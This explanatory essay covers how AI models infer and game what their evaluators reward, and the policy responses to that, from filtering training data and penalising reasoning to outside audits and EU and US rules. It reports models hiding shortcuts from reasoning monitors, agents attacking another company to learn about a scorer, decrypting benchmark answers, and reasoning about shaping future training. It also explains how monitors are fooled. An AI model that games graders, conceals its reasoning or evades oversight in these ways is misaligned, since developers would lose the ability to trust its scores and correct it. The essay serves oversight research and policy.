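If the support company finds that its model tailors its replies to the marker instead of the customers, it can tell the model less about the marker, keep descriptions of such markers out of its training data, change what training rewards, or let outsiders check the model and publish what they find. Each option has a drawback, and none fixes the marker, which would still overrate long replies.

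### Revealing less

A query budget limits how much a learner can find out. With three rewrites in the toy game, even an ideal learner can only narrow the 16 candidates to two, and then has to guess. But a writer who wants to please the editor has to guess too, and this can make revisions much less successful. In Yen and colleagues' experiments, when the critic knew the rubric, models met about twice as many of the requirements they had first failed.

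Query limits are also hard to enforce. An entrant can open more accounts, and Sun and colleagues copied LLM judges with only a few hundred to a few thousand verdicts. A learner could then practise on the copy without querying the judge again. The Ladder mechanism avoids counting queries by publishing only clear improvements, but it protects the labels of a fixed test, not a judge's general preferences.

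Coarser scores slow the learner down. Replacing a ten-point scale with pass or fail cuts the maximum information in each reply from 3.3 bits to 1, so a learner may need more than three times as many queries. It can still succeed, as it does in the toy game, where each reply is one bit.

Rotating the judges works only against errors that they do not share. Suppose customers would give a short reply 6 and a long one 5, but the company's judge adds 3 points for length, so the long reply wins 8 to 6. If the company picks at random among four judges and only this one overrates length, the long reply averages 5.75, below the short reply's 6. If all four overrate length equally, the long reply still averages 8. The self-praising refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiments also won over a judge not used in training, so some weaknesses are common to several judges.

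A company gets the most protection from a judge that it keeps out of training and uses only to check the finished model. This works best the first time. If the company trains ten versions and releases the one that the withheld judge scores highest, it starts to select for that judge's errors, just as an analyst who keeps reusing a holdout set starts to overfit to it.

Keeping evaluation criteria secret also does not change a model's disposition. The agents in the July 2026 incident could not see their scorer, and many of them attacked another company to learn about the scorer.

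### People who have to meet the criteria

Secrecy does more harm when the learner is a person applying for a loan or a job. Researchers study this problem as strategic classification, a name taken from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. They model it as a game where an evaluator announces a rule and applicants then change their features, with some effort or expense, to satisfy it. For example, if a school admitted children because their parents owned many books, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

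Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose finances merit a score of at least 60, and applicants can add up to 10 points with tricks such as moving money between accounts before they apply. If the lender announces a pass mark of 60, people who merit only 50 can get through. Raising the pass mark to 70 keeps out everyone who merits less than 60. But an applicant who merits 65 then has to use the tricks too, and one who doesn't know them gets no loan. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2019) showed that defences of this kind burden qualified people, and that the burden can be heaviest for groups that already find it harder to change their scores.

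The lender could hide the pass mark instead. Some applicants who merit 65 would then guess that they would pass, do nothing and be turned down, while those who could afford an adviser would learn roughly what it was. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues call the accuracy an evaluator loses this way the price of opacity. They give conditions under which a secret rule makes more mistakes than a published one, so hiding the pass mark can hurt the lender too.

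A published rule need not invite gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan consider students who can divide their effort between studying and cheating. A student will study if an hour of studying raises the grade more than an hour of cheating. A teacher can often arrange this by giving a supervised exam more weight and easily copied homework less, and can then announce the weights.

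Disclosure laws mostly favor the people being judged, but they don't require evaluators to reveal everything. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit under Regulation B must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. However, the official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can list "length of residence" without giving the length that would have been enough. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates in advance that they will use an automated hiring tool and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

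European data protection law goes further. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The words "actually applied" point to the scoring rule and not only to the written rubric. If the company that did the scoring claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

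AI models have no such right of appeal, but people with a stake in their scores, such as a small supplier whose model has failed the support company's test, may also need reasons. Exam boards in England strike a reasonable compromise by publishing past papers with their mark schemes and keeping the next paper secret. Pupils can then learn what earns marks without learning the answers. The owner of an AI judge could likewise publish the criteria and give reasons for a failure, while keeping the test questions and the judge's exact prompt private.

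This compromise fails if the owner knows of a flaw in the scoring. Publishing the 3-point bonus for length would encourage padding, and concealing it would penalise suppliers whose models answer briefly because customers prefer short answers. The owner can avoid both problems only by removing the bonus.

### Keeping graders and tests out of training data

A model can also learn about evaluators from its pretraining data, before anyone evaluates it. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, November 2026) proposes that developers of potentially dangerous models filter details of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms out of that data. Cam, who works with Geodesic, a group that has spent several months on metagaming, expects filtering to make metagaming less useful and, for a while, to preserve developers' ability to catch alignment failures.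 The proposal is narrower than the one in an earlier post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, whose bluntest version would remove whole discussion forums and most published machine learning research.

Cam acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and Geodesic is now running experiments. There is already some evidence from Marks and colleagues' study, in which the model exploited the held-out errors much less often when it was trained without the documents about reward models.

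Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, tested the effect of more general knowledge about evaluations. They trained three models on about 106 million tokens of invented documents describing seven typical features of evaluations, such as ethical dilemmas, placeholder names and unusually generous access. The documents contained no test questions. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, one model's refusals rose from 9.7% to 30.7% and another's from 8.0% to 22.7%. In scenarios that tempt a model to act against its employer, the first model's rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8%. Much of the change remained in answers where the model never mentioned a test, so a developer searching for such remarks would have missed it.

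The third model, however, refused less on AgentHarm after the training. Its rate of harmful actions in the tempting scenarios fell from 18.7% to 8.3%, but the rate for a copy trained on random web pages fell to 8.0%. The documents may also have made the models somewhat more cautious in general. One benchmark reports hypothetical and real prompts separately, and knowledge of tests should matter more for the hypothetical ones. The first model fit this pattern, but the second refused 15 points more often on both kinds of prompt. The experiment also tested only adding documents, so it does not show what removing them from a much larger collection would do.

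Filtering training data can remove knowledge from a model quite thoroughly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text about biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which then resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge. But the models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, and an agent with a web browser can look it up. Some of the agents in the July 2026 incident found the benchmark's paper online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified the web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

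Models would probably also guess what evaluators don't tell them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small training run against scheming in which the model's awareness of being evaluated rose even though the researchers had removed every example that showed it. The talk also reports that models regularly search their files for names such as "grader.py", which takes no inside knowledge because programmers commonly use such names. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found a related problem at Google DeepMind. Deleting some prompts did not remove a bad behaviour, such as blackmail in a contrived scenario, but keeping those prompts and having a different model write the example answers did.

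Both of those results concern examples used late in training, not the pretraining text that Cam wants to filter. They still make it likely that the habit of asking what a grader wants would survive filtering, though knowledge of specific evaluations might not. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned Apollo Research and METR in its reasoning. A filtered model may be unable to name its testers like this, or to recall that a particular benchmark has a weak checker. The agents of July 2026 also knew too little about their scorer, and they guessed wrong, so whether such ignorance is safer depends on what the model does next.

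Filtering does little harm to human researchers, because the documents stay public. The alternative is to stop publishing, and *Consider keeping your threat models private* concedes that this would deprive researchers outside the main laboratories of the latest thinking and lose the corrections that public forums provide. The greater harm from filtering is to AI assistance, because a model that has never read about evaluations would be a poor assistant to somebody designing one. The finding about prompts suggests that researchers could remedy this by giving the model the papers when it needs them.

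A company might also hesitate to remove its model's knowledge of tests out of self-interest. If that knowledge makes models look safer, the first company to remove it will publish worse scores than its competitors, even if its model behaves no worse with customers.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Developers could instead try to train models not to game their evaluators. An obvious way is to read the model's chain of thought and lower its reward whenever it plans a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty on reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

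The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

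A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a great improvement. The 26% increase refers to features of solutions, not to a count of shortcuts, but if shortcuts grew at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it openly mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. These rough figures suggest that the model often still admitted what it was doing, but in milder words.

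A calculation shows why a penalty on reasoning tends to work this way. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. If a model loses 0.5 points for planning a shortcut in writing, an honest attempt averages 0.3 points, a shortcut with a written plan earns 0.5, and a shortcut without one earns 1. Raising the penalty to 0.8 reduces the score for the shortcut with a written plan to 0.2, below the honest attempt, but the shortcut without one still earns 1. No penalty on the writing can change that, because it doesn't affect the reward for the shortcut itself.

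Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers find many faulty tasks by reading this reasoning. A developer who reads that a test accepts an empty file can repair the test, but would have to find the fault some other way if the model had been trained not to mention it.

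Other companies have made similar mistakes with less visible results. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that some of its graders could read the reasoning of recent models. This affected 1.5% of training episodes (single attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, the reasoning of three models had been exposed in 8% of episodes. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning barely changed its graders' scores, and that the models' reasoning was about as useful for monitoring as before. The small effect on scores probably explains why the results differed from Google's case, where the pressure on the reasoning was direct.

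Redwood's reviewer mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion but describes a case that the evidence would not detect. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in one in 1,000 of the affected episodes, and the grader penalizes the model only in those episodes. The model could learn to leave that remark out without affecting any average that OpenAI measured. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

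Not penalizing a model's reasoning does not guarantee that it stays informative, and may only delay the point at which it stops being so. The same review notes that training on a model's final answers can change how it reasons, and that models trained on the outputs of older models may inherit their faults. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on December 2, 2026, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

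A sounder way to change training is to change what it rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If reasoning about graders turned out to spread mainly through a few hundred badly specified tasks, a developer could repair or drop them. Finding and fixing those tasks takes work, and the developer would face the same difficulty that Mahmoud and colleagues met with rubrics, because even a better judge cannot reward criteria that nobody has written down.

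### Outside checks during training

Outsiders have usually tested models after training, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It points out that companies use models internally long before release, and that a model's safety depends partly on monitors and procedures that tests of the model alone don't cover.

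The evidence on reward-seeking supports the request. Højmark and colleagues could measure the growth of reward-seeking in o3 only because they could compare checkpoints, which an outsider with ordinary access cannot do.

Checkpoints may also contain warning signs that disappear later. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, that its current actions may be reinforced and so affect how later models act. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developer's goals. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Højmark and Newman want developers to search training transcripts for such reasoning and disclose what they find.

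Embedding exposes the company's most valuable secrets and makes the evaluators depend on access, and often income, from the company they are judging. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI, so it has an interest in the arrangement it recommends.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra worries that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. For instance, it is hard to tell whether a good result on an alignment benchmark means only that training has taught the model to game it. Cotra would rather have companies publish their evidence so that many people can debate what it means. The two proposals are fairly compatible, since an embedded evaluator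 could publish evidence that a company would otherwise withhold, but Cotra's objection is a good reason not to treat an early audit as a certificate of safety.

### What companies could report

For criteria inference, the most useful thing to publish would be how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about evaluation. Cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic asks Claude for this consistency in its published constitution, but its system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how close the model comes to achieving it.

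A company could report two rates for the same task, one when the model believes the grader rewards honesty and one when it believes the grader rewards finishing. The late checkpoint of o3 broke promises at such different rates under these two beliefs that either rate alone would have misled readers. peralice ran a cruder version of this comparison from outside the company in a couple of days by adding one sentence to a prompt, so the effort required is a weak reason for a company to report neither rate.

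The more serious drawback is that later models will read the reports. If a system card identifies the sentence that made a model behave, later models could learn from it what to look for. Authors can reduce this risk by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find a document and exclude it from training. Anthropic put one at the end of its account of the web research test. This protection depends on every developer searching for the string, and it does not stop an agent from opening the page.

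After a serious incident, a report by the company alone may not be enough. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks independent researchers need to lead the investigation or review it in depth. They would be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, the company would retrain a model without parts of its data to find out which parts had caused the behaviour.

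METR's own visit to OpenAI fell well short of this. There also would not be time to investigate every incident so closely. A METR survey published in May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and a full investigation of one could take months. Companies would need a rule for choosing the worst cases, and a rule written in advance would be harder to bend.

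### What current rules cover

None of the main rules for advanced AI names criteria inference. They reach some of its consequences under wider headings, as the table shows.

| Rule | Closest heading | What triggers action | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evading human oversight; misalignment with human intent | Set points in development; serious incidents and near misses; a material change in a model's capabilities or tendencies | The company, which reports to the European AI Office |
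| California's SB 53 | Evading a developer's control; deceiving the developer to defeat monitoring | Release of a new model; a critical safety incident | The developer, which reports incidents to the state within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | A safety incident | The developer, within 72 hours |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is the most detailed, and companies can choose to use it to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers the most advanced models. The chairs state in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. An appendix lists possible sources of serious risk. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these include the capability to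 evade oversight and a tendency toward misalignment with human intent.

The same appendix includes self-reasoning, such as a model's ability to know whether it is being evaluated. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is different from knowing what an evaluation rewards. Under the code, companies should also guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests. A model that raises its score by working out what the grader prefers could fall outside both provisions, unless the company treats this behavior as misalignment.

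Some of the code's procedures would suit the problem well. Samwald and colleagues require lighter tests throughout a model's development, at points that each company defines by time, computing power or stage of training. Under the existing text, a company could therefore test checkpoints for reward-seeking, but it could also choose other tests. The code also covers the readability of reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that researchers asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report how well outsiders can monitor their models, and that the code turns this request into a filing to the AI Office.

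The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions. A company may do without them if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark results, so if Deckenbach and colleagues are right, a model could qualify for the second exemption because it has been exposed to more text about safety tests.

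California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. Developers must report a model's deception only if it defeats their controls or monitoring and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. That exclusion is sensible, since companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests, but it means the late o3 checkpoint's broken promises would not have required a report.

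The laboratories' own frameworks also address the behaviour only indirectly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 placed sandbagging and undermining safeguards among its research categories, which carry lighter obligations than tracked categories such as biological weapons. Google's framework centres on broader dangers such as loss of control, but Google does assess the behaviour, and its report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on evaluation awareness and on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Anthropic publishes findings on grader awareness in its system cards, but Cheng pointed out in November 2026 that the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists some of its highest-priority goals, contained no goal for alignment.

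### Who would have to act, and when

Most of these duties begin with an incident or a new model. Reward-seeking can grow for months before either, so an earlier trigger would have to come from measurements during training. A developer could compare copies of each checkpoint that hold opposite beliefs about the grader. If the difference in their behaviour had clearly grown since the last comparison, the developer would identify the tasks that caused the growth and repair them before continuing training.

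Europe could do this without a new law. The code already calls for companies to reassess their safety framework when a model has developed "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities", and its chairs asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance as the technology develops. The Office could state that a marked rise in reward-seeking counts as such a change. In California and New York, where the duty to report depends on the definition of an incident, legislators would have to add the measurement to what developers publish about each model.

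Other duties fall on whoever owns the evaluator. Lenders and employers should have to explain each rejection their systems make, which the law already requires in part. Benchmark developers are best placed to mark their documents for exclusion from training, and can do so only before they publish.

Companies might game a fixed trigger, as models game a fixed test. Højmark and colleagues' tests use preferences about coding style, and a developer that knew which preferences an inspector would use could train its model to ignore them. The inspector could publish the method and the size of difference that counts, but choose new preferences for every inspection.
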